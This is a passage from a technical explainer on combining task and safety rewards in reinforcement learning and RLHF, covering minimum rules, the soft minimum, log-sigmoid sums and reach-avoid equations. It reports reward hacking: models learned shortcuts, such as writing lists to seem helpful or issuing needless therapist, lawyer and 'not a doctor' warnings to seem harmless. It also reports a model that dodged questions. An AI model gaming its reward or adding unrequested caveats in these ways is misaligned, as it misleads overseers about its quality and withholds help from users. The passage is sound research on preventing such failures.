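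*Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) recommends averaging first when a person benefits from many runs of a policy, and averaging last when everything depends on a single run. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives medical treatment as an example of the second case, since each patient goes through it once. Similarly, someone who meets the robot on a fast crossing gets no protection from its cautious crossings on other days. Averaging first makes more sense for harm that builds up over many crossings, such as wear on the floor.

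### Adding up minimums step by step

Taking the minimum for each outcome means comparing the total task score with the total safety score after the crossing is over. Most learning algorithms can't easily do this because they rely on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the expected sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state. The equation works for a return because a return can be split into the next reward and the discounted rewards that follow.

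The lower of two totals can't always be found by taking the minimum for each part of an episode and adding the results. Suppose a robot has so far collected 1 for the task and 0 for safety, and will later collect 0 for the task and 1 for safety. The minimum is 0 for each part but 1 for the whole episode. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* gives this failure to add up as the reason many methods can't optimise the average of a non-linear rule.

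An obvious way round the problem is to take the minimum at every step and add up the results. This gives an ordinary reward that any algorithm can use, but it changes the objective. Compare two crossings of two steps each, without discounting:

| Crossing | Step 1 (task, safety) | Step 2 (task, safety) | Minimum of the totals | Sum of the minimums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
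| Steady | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The alternating crossing scores higher if we take the lower of the two totals, but the steady one scores higher if we take the lower score at each step and add up the results. The sum of the minimums is never larger than the minimum of the totals, because each step adds no more than its task score and no more than its safety score.

Step-by-step minimums work badly when the task reward arrives all at once. The delivery robot gets 10 at the door and 0 at every other step. If its safety score runs from 0 to 1, every step before the door earns 0, whether the robot keeps well away from people or brushes past them. The only safety score that affects the return is the one at the door. A signed safety margin partly fixes this, because a violation then takes the reward below 0, but the robot still gains nothing on the way by keeping more than the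 required clearance. (A designer can also take the lowest safety margin over the whole crossing, which needs methods of its own.)

### Gambling on a good outcome

If the designer takes the lower reward for each outcome, the agent still maximises the average of these minimums, so good crossings can make up for bad ones. Suppose a robot taking a risky route has a 60% chance of scoring 1 on both task and safety. Otherwise it delivers the parcel but hits someone, and its safety score is 0. The risky route's expected minimum is 0.6. A slower route that always scores 0.5 on both has an expected minimum of 0.5, so the robot takes the risky route and hits someone on 40% of crossings.

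The indifference test for penalties also applies here. With these scores, the robot takes the risky route whenever that route's chance of success is above one half. If the designer lowers the score for a collision from 0 to −10, the risky route's average falls to 0.6 − 4 = −3.4 and the robot takes the slower route. With the minimum rule, the designer therefore doesn't need to choose a weight but still has to decide how bad a collision is.

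*Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* calls the average of a combined score "naturally risk-aware". This is only partly true when the combined score is the minimum. The minimum penalizes outcomes that are high on one score and low on the other, which is why the coin flip drops from 0.55 to 0.1. But when both scores rise and fall together, the minimum rises and falls in proportion, so an even chance of scoring 1 on both or 0 on both is worth exactly as much as a certain 0.5 on both.

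To make the robot cautious about such gambles, the designer needs a reward curve that flattens as the score rises. If the reward is the square root of the minimum, the risky route is still worth 0.6 on average, but the slower one is now worth √0.5, or about 0.71. Applying such a curve is easy when each outcome gets a single score at the end, as a language model's response often does, but much harder when the return builds up over many steps.

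### What a single reward can express

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, worked out which goals of this kind a designer can turn into an ordinary reward, meaning a single number (scalar) that depends only on the current state and action (Markovian).

Skalse and Abate start with several rewards and a rule that ranks all policies by their expected returns on those rewards. With a task reward and a safety reward, the rule might rank policies by the lower of the two returns, put safety first and use the task only to break ties, or maximise one return subject to a limit on the other. They then ask whether any single reward ranks every policy in the same order, with the same discount factor and the same environment, including its states, actions and transition probabilities.

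They prove that such a reward exists only if a weighted sum of the original rewards would give the right order. For the minimum of two expected returns, a single reward therefore works only if one return is lower than or equal to the other for every policy, in which case the other never matters. No single reward works for the safety-first ranking or the constrained formulation either, apart from a few trivial cases.

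The coin flip shows why no reward can reproduce the ranking by minimum of averages. When the robot makes one choice, between fast and timid, the coin flip's expected return under any reward is halfway between those of the two policies it mixes, so it can't be higher than both. But the ranking by minimum of averages puts the coin flip first, with 0.55 against 0.1 for each of the others.

The full proof extends this idea to many steps. A policy's expected return is found by multiplying the reward for each action in each state by how often the policy takes that action there, after discounting, and adding up the results. The return is therefore a linear function of these frequencies. If it depends on them only through the task return and the safety return, it must be a weighted sum of those two. Skalse and Abate compare this to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which shows that,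 under certain assumptions, a group's preferences must be a weighted sum of its members' preferences.

The theorem covers the minimum of the averages but not the average of the minimums, which depends on how the two scores occur together as well as on their averages. If a language model's response gets one task score and one safety score, the lower of the two is an ordinary reward. If the task takes many steps, the designer can add running totals of both scores to the state and give the lower total as the reward when the episode ends. Adding the totals changes the states, so the theorem's conditions no longer hold. It also gives the agent more situations to learn about, and the agent gets no reward until the end.

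A designer mainly cares about the best policy, so they might require the reward only to put that policy first, not to order every policy correctly. Skalse and Abate show that a reward can do this for any policy that always takes the same action in a given state. It gives 0 for the policy's own actions and −1 for all others. But the designer would need to know the policy in advance, which removes the reason for training. Skalse and Abate also point out that training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to rank imperfect ones properly too. Even the weaker requirement can't be met for the coin flip, because no ordinary reward makes a random choice the only optimal policy.

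The second theorem is about the curve that would make the robot cautious. If two rewards rank all conceivable sequences of states and actions in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one return equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. So no change to the step-by-step reward can turn a return into its square root. Exceptions exist when only some sequences are possible, for example when paths branch and never rejoin. To use them, the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward would not carry over to another environment.

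An agent can still maximize the lower of two returns by estimating each one separately and adjusting its policy to raise whichever is lower. Skalse and Abate outline a method of this type for any differentiable combination of returns, though they don't test it. The minimum isn't differentiable where the two returns are equal, so they suggest using a smooth approximation.

### The dispute over scalar rewards

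These theorems bear on a wider disagreement about whether a single scalar reward is enough. In the 2021 paper "Reward is enough", Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. Vamplew and colleagues quote them as writing that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and risk-seeking or risk-averse preferences. They regarded methods with several rewards as solutions to special cases.

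Vamplew and colleagues reply that Silver's group has this backwards. A single reward is a list of rewards with one entry, so a method that handles several rewards also handles one, but the reverse isn't true. Weighted sums miss some compromises, as the three policies showed, and a strict order of priorities can't be written as one number.

Their other main argument is that an agent that receives its scores separately can adapt when priorities change, because it can learn about all the scores, including those that matter little at present. If a hospital took over the delivery robot and wanted it to keep further away from patients, it could adjust quickly using what it had already learned if it had been trained on separate scores. A robot trained on one combined number would have no record of how each score had contributed. Vamplew and colleagues also argue that building very capable AI systems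 around a single reward would make unsafe or unethical behaviour more likely.

Skalse and Abate's results support Vamplew's group on what a reward can represent. They count against the claim about risk-averse preferences, at least for a reward that has to work in any environment. They do less to undermine the main proposal of Silver's group, which needs only some reward that produces intelligent behaviour when an agent maximises it. Vamplew and colleagues overstate their case when they say that methods with several rewards can directly optimise any measure the designer wants, because such methods still have to deal with the failure of the Bellman equation.

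Most designers first choose between a sum and a minimum. Taking the minimum at each step, or for each complete response, still produces a single number.

### Putting the two scores on one scale

The minimum rule compares the task score directly with the safety score, so the units matter. Suppose a robot's task score runs from 0 to 1 and its safety score is its distance in metres from the nearest person. It can take a direct route, with a task score of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.4, or a wider one, with a task score of 0.6 and a safety score of 0.6. The minimums are 0.4 and 0.6, so the rule favours the wider route.

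If the designer measures the same distances in feet, the clearances become about 1.3 and 2.0. The task score is now the lower one on both routes, so the minimums are 0.9 and 0.6. The change of units therefore makes the robot choose the direct route, which passes closer to people.

A change of units can also affect a weighted sum, but the designer can cancel the effect by changing the weight. Adding a constant to every route's safety score doesn't change which route has the highest sum, because all the totals rise equally, but it can reverse the result under the minimum rule. In the example in metres, adding 0.5 to both safety scores makes the minimums 0.9 and 0.6. The winner under the minimum rule therefore depends on both the size of a unit and the position of zero.

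Designers often start by rescaling both scores to run from 0 to 1. However, the midpoint of the task range isn't necessarily as far from acceptable as the midpoint of the safety range. The designer could instead choose two reference points for each score, with 0 as the worst acceptable level and 1 as the level beyond which improvement no longer matters. Deciding which levels of speed and clearance are equally good still requires a judgement about how much safety is worth, much like choosing a weight.

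### The minimum as a logical "and"

If both scores can take only the same two values, one for success and one for failure, the scale problem disappears and the minimum acts as a logical "and". Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020) use this in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* to combine skills an agent has already learned. Their theory assumes that all tasks share one environment, that an action taken in a given state always has the same result, and that tasks differ only in which end states, or goals, give the higher final reward.

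For example, one task might be to reach the left side of an area and another to reach the bottom. The minimum of their rewards is high only in the bottom-left corner. Earlier researchers approximated the combined task, "left and bottom", by averaging the rewards, but the average also gives some credit for stopping at the top left, where the agent has completed only one task.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues wanted the agent to do the combined task without further training, by taking the minimum of the values it had already learned. Ordinary values aren't enough for this because they reflect only the nearest goal. An agent that has learned the shortest route to the left side, for example, may not have learned how to reach the corner. The researchers therefore trained the agent to store a separate value for every goal, with a large penalty for ending at a different one. Taking the lower of the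 two stored values for each goal then gives the correct values for the combined task.

*A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) shows that the agent can do the same thing more simply. If there are only two possible final rewards, a task is a list of wanted goals. The agent can learn one set of values with every goal wanted and another with none wanted, then use the first set for goals on the list and the second for the rest. Joining two tasks with "and" means keeping the goals that appear on both lists.

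This fails in theory when actions have uncertain results, because the agent can no longer work out the best policy by looking at one goal at a time. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof give an example in which the best policy can differ for every list of wanted goals, and ten goals make 1,024 possible lists. Nangue Tasse and colleagues nevertheless found, in their own experiments with such actions, that combined policies were optimal or very close to it.

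A more serious limitation for safety is that this "and" applies only to where the agent ends up. A robot told to reach room C and not room A can drive through room A on the way. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Leahy, Mann and Serlin, 2023) deals with this by adding penalties for the route. The penalty for an ordinary step is multiplied once in an unwanted region, and twice by the same number in a region that the designer has marked as dangerous. For example, if the ordinary penalty is 0.1 and the multiplier is 20, the other two penalties are 2 and 40.

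When actions have deterministic results, the multiplier is the number of extra steps the agent may take to avoid an unwanted region. So the minimum determines which destinations count, but the agent's route still depends on a penalty, with the usual questions about how large it should be.

### When the higher score stops counting

The minimum rule also makes learning harder, because the reward rises only when the lower score rises. If a robot starts training with a safety score of 0.1 and a task score of 0.2, it can raise its task score to 0.8 and then lose that progress without any change in its reward, as long as its safety score stays at 0.1.

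Likewise, when the task score is 0.2, the safety score can fall from 1.0 to 0.3 without changing the reward. The reward therefore does little to teach a robot to be careful while it is still bad at its job, which is a serious drawback if the robot is learning around people.

Scores of 0 or 1 make the problem worse. If a beginner delivers the parcel on one crossing in ten and stays safe on one in ten, and the two are independent, it does both on only one crossing in a hundred, and the minimum rule rewards only that one. A sum with equal weights would give it some reward on 19 in a hundred, although that reward might teach it to pursue only the easier goal.

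In one experiment in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li and colleagues used the minimum rule to combine a score for correct answers to maths problems with a score for negative answers. Only about 5% of the problems had a negative correct answer, so the rule could reward the model only on those. The smaller of two models learned less from this rule than from the correctness score alone. In other tests, the rule collapsed much as a plain sum did.

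## Smooth alternatives to the minimum

The minimum rule gives a robot no credit for improving whichever score is higher, while a weighted sum lets a high score make up for a low one. A designer may want a rule in between that rewards every improvement but gives most of the credit for raising the lower score.

### The soft minimum

For two scores r₁ and r₂, the soft minimum is

−(1/k) log(e^(−k·r₁) + e^(−k·r₂))

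where log is the natural logarithm and k is a positive number that the designer chooses. The lower score contributes the larger exponential, so it has more influence on the result. The table shows what happens to a crossing with scores of 0.2 and 0.8 as k grows.

| k | Soft minimum | With (log 2)/k added | Weight on the lower score | Weight on the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −6.44 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
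| 1 | −0.24 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The formula gives very low numbers when k is small because it subtracts (log 2)/k even when the two scores are equal. With that amount added back, the reward moves from the average, 0.5, towards the minimum, 0.2, as k grows. The subtracted amount is the same for every outcome, so it doesn't affect how outcomes rank when each gets a single reward. If the designer applies the formula at every step, however, the subtraction penalizes each extra step. With k at 1, the penalty is 0.69 per step, and a robot might end the episode early to avoid it.

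The weights show how much the reward rises for a small rise in each score. Each weight is that score's exponential divided by the sum of both exponentials. If a beginner robot has a safety score of 0.1 and a task score of 0.2, and k is 5, raising the task score to 0.8 adds about 0.09 to the reward. Under the strict minimum, it would add nothing. Raising the safety score by the same amount, to 0.7, adds about 0.18.

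Even a mild soft minimum can select compromises that no weighted sum selects. It picks the balanced policy over the fast and timid ones from the previous section once k passes about 0.5. The scores still need a common scale because k multiplies them. For example, a k of 5 for scores out of 1 has the same effect as a k of 0.05 for scores out of 100.

*Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) uses a different formula with a similar name, which averages the scores themselves using weights like those in the table. The result always lies between the minimum and the plain average, but it can fall when a score improves, which the soft minimum never does. With k at 5 and one score fixed at 0.2, raising the other from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the reward from 0.255 to 0.228, because the better score loses weight faster than it gains value.

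Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *C-MORAL*, used the soft minimum to train a language model that edits drug molecules. The model had to improve some properties of a molecule without spoiling others. They scored each candidate on each property relative to other candidates for the same molecule, then combined these relative scores with k set to 1. The model succeeded on 33.7% of test molecules before this training, 9.5% after training with a plain average of the relative scores, and 37.3% after training with the soft minimum. Rescaling each property around its own target raised the success rate further, to 47.0%, so the choice of scale mattered as well as the rule for combining scores.

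### Adding log-probabilities

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived another smooth rule from the way developers usually train reward models. People compare pairs of responses, and the reward model learns scores whose difference predicts the choice:

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model.

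Only differences between scores are meaningful in this model, so Wang and colleagues choose a reference response for each prompt and count a response as good if people would prefer it to the reference. If the response scores r and the reference scores r_ref, the centred score is r − r_ref, and the probability that the response is good is σ(r − r_ref).

The next step is to find the reward that makes a language model favour good responses. Wang and colleagues want the trained model to give each response a probability proportional to

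original probability × P(good)

If RLHF's usual penalty for drifting away from the original model has a strength of 1, the ideal result of training is a model that gives each response a probability proportional to

original probability × e^reward

The two expressions match when the reward is log P(good), which is log σ(r − r_ref). (Changing the strength of the penalty changes both expressions in the same way.)

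With two scores, the aim is a response that is good in both respects. If the two judgements are independent, the probability of this is the product of the separate probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

reward = log σ(r₁ − ref₁) + log σ(r₂ − ref₂)

The independence assumption applies to judgements of a single response to a single prompt, so helpful responses can still be more harmful in general. The assumption fails if the same doubt affects both judgements. Suppose half of all judges think a question about drug doses comes from a nurse and find the answer both helpful and harmless, while the other half suspect it comes from a drug abuser and find the answer neither. The true probability that a judge finds the answer both helpful and harmless is 0.5, but the formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Two separate reward models can't show this difference, because each scores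 only one property.

Consider two responses with the same total of centred scores:

| Centred scores | Plain sum | Log-sigmoid sum | Probability of being good in both respects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and −2 | 2 | −0.02 − 2.13 = −2.15 | 12% |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | −0.31 − 0.31 = −0.63 | 53% |

A plain sum gives the two responses the same reward, while the log-sigmoid sum gives the second a clearly higher one. For the first response, a small gain in the weaker score raises the log-sigmoid sum about 49 times as much as the same gain in the stronger score.

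The sum of log σ terms resembles the minimum rule only when at least one score is above its reference. Far below the reference, log σ(x) is almost equal to x, so the rule nearly adds two bad scores together. Centred scores of −6 and −2 give −8.13, and scores of −4 and −4 give −8.04, whereas the strict minimum would separate these pairs by two points. The sum therefore gives less protection against the worst safety failures when the responses are also unhelpful.

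The references largely set the balance between objectives, as weights do in a sum. If the designer lowers the reference for helpfulness, responses pass it sooner, further gains in helpfulness add little to the combined reward, and training concentrates on harmlessness.

### The helpful-and-harmless experiments

Wang and colleagues tested the rule on a small version of PaLM 2, a Google language model. They trained one reward model for helpfulness on about 44,000 human comparisons and one for harmlessness on about 42,000, keeping half of each set for training the language model. They then trained the language model for 20,000 steps, repeating this with drift penalties of different strengths.

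Wang and colleagues used a weighted sum of the raw scores as their baseline, trying weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reporting the best, which put 0.6 on helpfulness. They set their own rule's helpfulness reference at roughly the 75th percentile of the original model's responses to each prompt. A trained model's response counted as a win only if it beat the original model's median response on both helpfulness and harmlessness, as scored by a larger reward model not used in training.

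The log-sigmoid sum won more often than the baseline at every level of drift, though Wang and colleagues show the win rates only as curves, without exact figures. Its lead when the model had barely moved from the original is the best evidence for the "and" effect, because such a model has had little chance to exploit errors in the reward models. They found the same lead without any training, by drawing up to 191 responses from the original model and keeping the one with the highest combined reward. The log-sigmoid sum also gave responses whose two scores were closer together, whereas the weighted sum often gave one high score and one low one.

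The gap grew at high levels of drift, which Wang and colleagues attribute to reward hacking, in which the measured score rises while the responses get worse. Models trained on a single raw score learned shortcuts, such as writing lists to seem helpful or telling people to see a therapist or lawyer to seem harmless. The log-sigmoid made these shortcuts much less common because it adds almost no reward for raising a score that is already high.

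The judge in the combined experiment was trained on the same human comparisons as the training rewards, so it could share some of their errors. A retest by another group was also less favourable. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, applied the log-sigmoid to a single reward while training Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. After adjusting for response length, a judge preferred the trained model's responses to the starting version's 0.1% of the time with the raw reward, 47.6% with the log-sigmoid and 70.8% with a plain sigmoid of the centred score. The log-sigmoid therefore prevented most of the collapse but left the model slightly worse than the starting version.

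The log-sigmoid can't rise above 0 but has no lower limit, and Fu and colleagues argue that a reward should be bounded to keep training stable. When two scores are added, a case they did not test, bounding each one also limits how much a safety failure can lower the total. With two plain sigmoids, a response that was certain to fail on safety could still earn almost 1 for helpfulness, about as much as the total for a response with an even chance of being good in each respect.

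### A threshold with a steeper penalty below it

In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) based their rule on the Inada conditions from economics, which describe how satisfaction depends on the amount of a good, such as bread. More bread is always better, but each extra piece adds less satisfaction than the one before, and the first crumbs are worth an enormous amount to someone who is starving.

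Their "Inada Reward Transformation" changes each score before the scores are added. It has a threshold τ (tau) for an acceptable score and a penalty factor β (beta) for scores below it. In the version they preferred, a score r becomes

- log(r − τ + 1) if r is above τ
- β(r − τ) if r is at or below τ

A third setting controls how quickly the upper part flattens, and can make it a straight line instead. When τ is 0 and β is 2, a score of 4 becomes 1.61, a score of 1 becomes 0.69, and a score of −2 becomes −4.

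Maura-Rivero and colleagues mainly transformed the harmlessness score and left helpfulness alone. A response with a helpfulness of 4 and a harmlessness of −2 then gets 4 − 4 = 0, while a response with 1 on both gets 1.69. But a helpfulness of 6 would raise the first response's total to 2, above the second's. The slope below the threshold stays at β however low the harmlessness score falls, so the rule lacks the feature of the Inada conditions that would matter most for safety, a penalty that steepens without limit.

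They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the same kind of helpfulness and harmlessness data and compared it with a model trained on the unweighted sum. They tried 24 combinations of the three harmlessness settings and chose the one above based on its results on separate validation data. A larger Gemma model judged the responses to about 2,000 test prompts for each property.

On harmlessness, the new model won about 34% of all comparisons, lost about 11% and tied the rest, so it won 75% of the comparisons that had a winner. On helpfulness, it won 52% of the comparisons that had a winner. The baseline model had learned some odd behaviors, such as answering a question about hot dog toppings with a smiley face and a warning that it was not a doctor.

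The extra penalty mattered: with β at 1 instead of 2, the model often dodged questions, and its win rate on helpfulness fell to 7%. Straightening the upper part of the curve had less effect, and the model's win rates were 65% on harmlessness and 60% on helpfulness.

The full set of trials makes these results look less secure. With β at 1 and a straight upper part, the transformation only subtracts τ from every harmlessness score, which can't change which of two responses has the higher total. Yet when τ was −1, the judge's average preference for the new model on helpfulness was 0.63, counting ties as half a win. The headline result on harmlessness, measured in the same way, was 0.61. Subtracting a constant shouldn't change the best policy, but it moved the results about as much as the transformation behind the headline result did. The standard errors of about 0.01 reflect the number of test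 prompts and don't capture this variation between training runs.

### Comparisons with the strict minimum

Neither the log-sigmoid study nor the Inada study used a strict or soft minimum as a baseline. Wang and colleagues compared their rule with a tuned weighted sum, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared theirs only with an unweighted sum. Their experiments therefore don't show whether a smoothed minimum works better than a strict one, or whether the Inada transformation works better than a weighted sum with well-chosen weights.

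They also didn't test the two transformations against each other, though they disagree about the threshold. Maura-Rivero and colleagues use one threshold for all prompts and call this more principled and scalable than a reference for each prompt. Wang and colleagues found that training on helpfulness went worse with a fixed reference of 0 than with the raw score. Their explanation is that adding the same amount to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt doesn't change its predictions about which response people prefer, so a score of 0 may be good for one prompt and poor for another.

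Williams compared seven rules for combining scores, including the strict minimum, a weighted sum and the weighted average that can fall when a score improves. He trained small language models using scores from separate preference models for 12 principles, including helpfulness, toxicity and factuality. In tests on a version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, every rule beat training on a single preference model, but the differences between the rules were indistinguishable from noise.

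Scores on some of the principles were fairly strongly correlated, and a sum and a minimum tend to agree when scores rise and fall together. GPT-4 Turbo also judged which response was better overall, so a rule could have raised the lowest score without winning more comparisons.

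## When safety must hold at every step

The rules so far combine a task score with a safety score. A robot that takes many steps also has a safety score for each step, and adding these up can hide a crash. Suppose one path has safety margins of 5, 4, −1, 5 and 5, and another has a margin of 2 at every step. The first path has the higher sum, 18 to 10, even though the robot hits someone at the third step. Scoring each path by its lowest margin instead ranks the safe path higher, 2 to −1.

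A large penalty for the collision would also reverse the order of the sums. But a longer path would need a larger penalty, because every additional safe step adds to the total. The worst margin stays at −1 however many safe steps the path contains.

### Carrying the worst margin backwards

The lowest margin depends on the whole path, but an algorithm can find it one step at a time, working back from the last step. Each step's value is the lower of its own margin and the next step's value. On the path with the crash, the values from first step to last are −1, −1, −1, 5 and 5. The first two steps have margins of 5 and 4 but a value of −1, because the robot is already on course to crash.

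If the robot can choose between actions, it takes the one that leads to the highest value:

V(s) = min{margin(s), max over actions of V(next state)}

*CrossSafe* (2026) presents this equation as part of Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory for working out where a system can stay safe. V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will meet from state s onwards if it acts to keep that minimum as large as possible. The robot can avoid harm for ever if V(s) is positive, but not if it is negative. For example, a robot rolling towards someone too fast to stop in time still has a positive margin, but its value is negative because it can no longer avoid a collision. The equation therefore identifies irrecoverable states without the assumption, needed to calculate a safe penalty, about how long a mistake takes to cause harm.

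Engineers traditionally solve such equations on a grid of states. The computation grows exponentially with the number of variables, and *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) puts the practical limit at about five variables. Reinforcement learning can handle more, but only if the equation is modified first.

### Why learning needs a discount

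The equation can have wrong solutions as well as the right one. If the robot stays parked with a margin of 2, the equation becomes V = min(2, V). The correct value is 2, but −7 also satisfies the equation, so an algorithm that started with a guess of −7 would never correct it.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, dealt with this by adding a discount. The result is the discounted safety Bellman equation:

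V(s) = (1 − γ) × margin(s) + γ × min{margin(s), max over actions of V(next state)}

Here γ works as the probability that the episode continues after each step. If the episode ends now, only the current margin counts, which gives the first part of the formula. If it continues, the worst margin counts as before.

With a γ of 0.9, the parked robot's estimate changes as follows:

- first update: 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−7) = −6.1
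- second update: 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−6.1) = −5.29
- third update: 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−5.29) = −4.56

The error starts at 9 and shrinks by a tenth with each update, so the estimate approaches 2. An update is a contraction if it always brings any two estimates closer together by at least a fixed factor. The standard convergence proofs for these learning methods depend on this property.

The discount also distorts the answer. On the path with the crash, a γ of 0.9 gives these values, working back from the collision:

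- step 3: 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × (−1) = −1
- step 2: 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.5
- step 1: 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = 0.05

The value at step 1 is positive, so the robot looks safe two steps before it hits someone. This discount can only make the value too optimistic, because the formula mixes in the current margin, which is never lower than the worst one. With a γ of 0.99, the value at step 1 is −0.89. As *λ-Reachability* (2026) notes, the solution approaches the true worst margin as γ approaches 1. But learning slows, since at 0.99 an update may remove only 1% of the error.

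Fisac and colleagues checked their learned values against exact and numerical solutions, then learned safe behaviour for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls their way of introducing the discount ad hoc, and *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes an alternative update meant to keep the boundary between safe and unsafe states where it lies in the original theory.

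### Reaching a goal without a violation on the way

A robot can get an excellent worst margin by never moving. Hsu and colleagues therefore added a goal margin, which is positive inside the target area and negative outside it. (They use the opposite signs, so that negative numbers are good.) Their reach-avoid equation, before discounting, is

V(s) = min{safety margin(s), max{goal margin(s), max over actions of V(next state)}}

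The inner maximum takes the value of arriving now or later, whichever is higher. At each step before arrival, the outer minimum caps that value at the safety margin. V is positive only if the robot can reach the target without a safety violation first.

The discounted version mixes in the lower of the two current margins:

V(s) = (1 − γ) × min{goal margin(s), safety margin(s)} + γ × [the right-hand side above]

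The table shows a short trip to the door, where the robot then stays.

| Step | Goal margin | Safety margin | Value, no discount | Value, γ = 0.99 | Value, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 3 (at the door) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Without a discount, the trip has a value of 0.3, set by its tightest moment, while a robot that never left its starting point would get −2. With a γ of 0.9, the value at step 1 is negative even though the trip is safe and successful. This discount errs towards caution, unlike the one for safety alone. Hsu and colleagues prove that any state whose discounted value indicates success allows a safe arrival, and that, under mild conditions, the equation misses fewer of the states that allow one as γ approaches 1.

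A designer can't get the same result by solving for safety and arrival separately. From some states, the robot can reach the door or stay safe, but not both. From others, it can't stay safe forever but can reach the door before becoming unsafe, which counts as a success here.

The proof applies to the exact solution, but a neural network only approximates that solution. Hsu and colleagues therefore treat the trained policy as untrusted and run it under a supervisor that uses a model of the system to check what would happen next.

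### Staying safe after arrival

The reach-avoid equation ignores everything after the robot reaches its target, so a robot that speeds through the door and falls down the stairs behind it has succeeded. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, score the whole trip instead:

min{best goal margin at any time, worst safety margin at any time}

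This is again the minimum of two scores, each taken from a single moment of the trip. Sharpless and colleagues show that it splits into two problems that existing methods can solve. The agent first learns the safety value of every state, which is the highest minimum safety margin it can maintain from that state on. It then solves an ordinary reach-avoid problem, using the lower of the goal margin and that safety value in place of the goal margin. For example, if the robot reaches the door with a goal margin of 1 but is moving too fast to avoid the stairs, giving it a safety value of −0.4, the arrival counts as −0.4.

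They score a task with two targets in a similar way, by taking the best goal margin for each target and using the lower of the two. Reaching one target then counts only to the extent that the agent can still reach the other. In their simulations, a hopping robot learned to jump into one target without diving, so that it could continue to the next. An F-16 learned to enter a region of airspace without crashing afterwards.

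Both tasks require memory. A robot standing between two targets should go to the one it hasn't visited, but it can't determine which that is from its position alone. Sharpless and colleagues add the best goal margin and worst safety margin so far to the state (or, for two targets, the best margin so far for each), and prove that no further history would help. Their theory assumes that each action has one definite result. They report that, with little or no tuning, their method succeeds more often, commits fewer violations and finishes faster than several Lagrangian and earlier reachability methods.

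### Keeping the cost of the trip down

A reach-avoid value records whether the robot can arrive safely, but not how much energy it uses. Adding an energy penalty to the reward would bring back the weighted sum, which trades energy against safe arrival at a fixed rate. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) instead minimises the total cost, such as energy use, among policies that reach the goal safely.

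RC-PPO includes the accumulated cost in the state and learns to act under different upper limits on that cost. Staying under the limit becomes another condition for success, so the problem is again one of reaching a target. The minimum cost is the lowest limit that still allows success. In simulated robot tasks, RC-PPO reached the goal about as often as existing methods, with up to 57% lower cumulative cost.

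RC-PPO assumes deterministic actions. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead consider cases like a warehouse vehicle among workers whose movements it can't predict. The vehicle should use as little energy as possible while arriving safely with at least a probability p that the designer sets.

Pan and colleagues use a version of the reach-avoid equation that averages over possible next states. If we reverse their signs and set their scale to 1, arrival has a value of 1 and a violation has a value of −1. A positive value is then a lower bound on the probability of safe arrival, so a value of 0.8 means that probability is at least 80%.

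The bound becomes weak on long trips because each step of delay multiplies the value by γ. With a γ of 0.99, a robot that is certain to arrive safely after 100 steps has a value of only 0.37. Pan and colleagues correct for this by dividing the value by the average discount over successful trips. The result is a better estimate of the probability of arriving safely, but it is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

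Training then reduces cost in states where the estimate is above p and raises the chance of safe arrival in other states. On two deterministic tasks, with equal training, the new method arrived safely in 78.5% and 88.7% of attempts, compared with 62.3% and 74.0% for RC-PPO. On a hopping robot with noisy actions, setting p to 0 produced an agent that barely moved. Values from 0.1 to 0.7 gave high success rates at moderate cost, while higher values raised the cost sharply and improved success only slightly.

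The main experiments used a p of 0.5. Some of the failures this allows are harmless, such as not arriving, but if people were in the room, a designer would want a separate and much stricter limit on collisions.

### One value for task reward and safety

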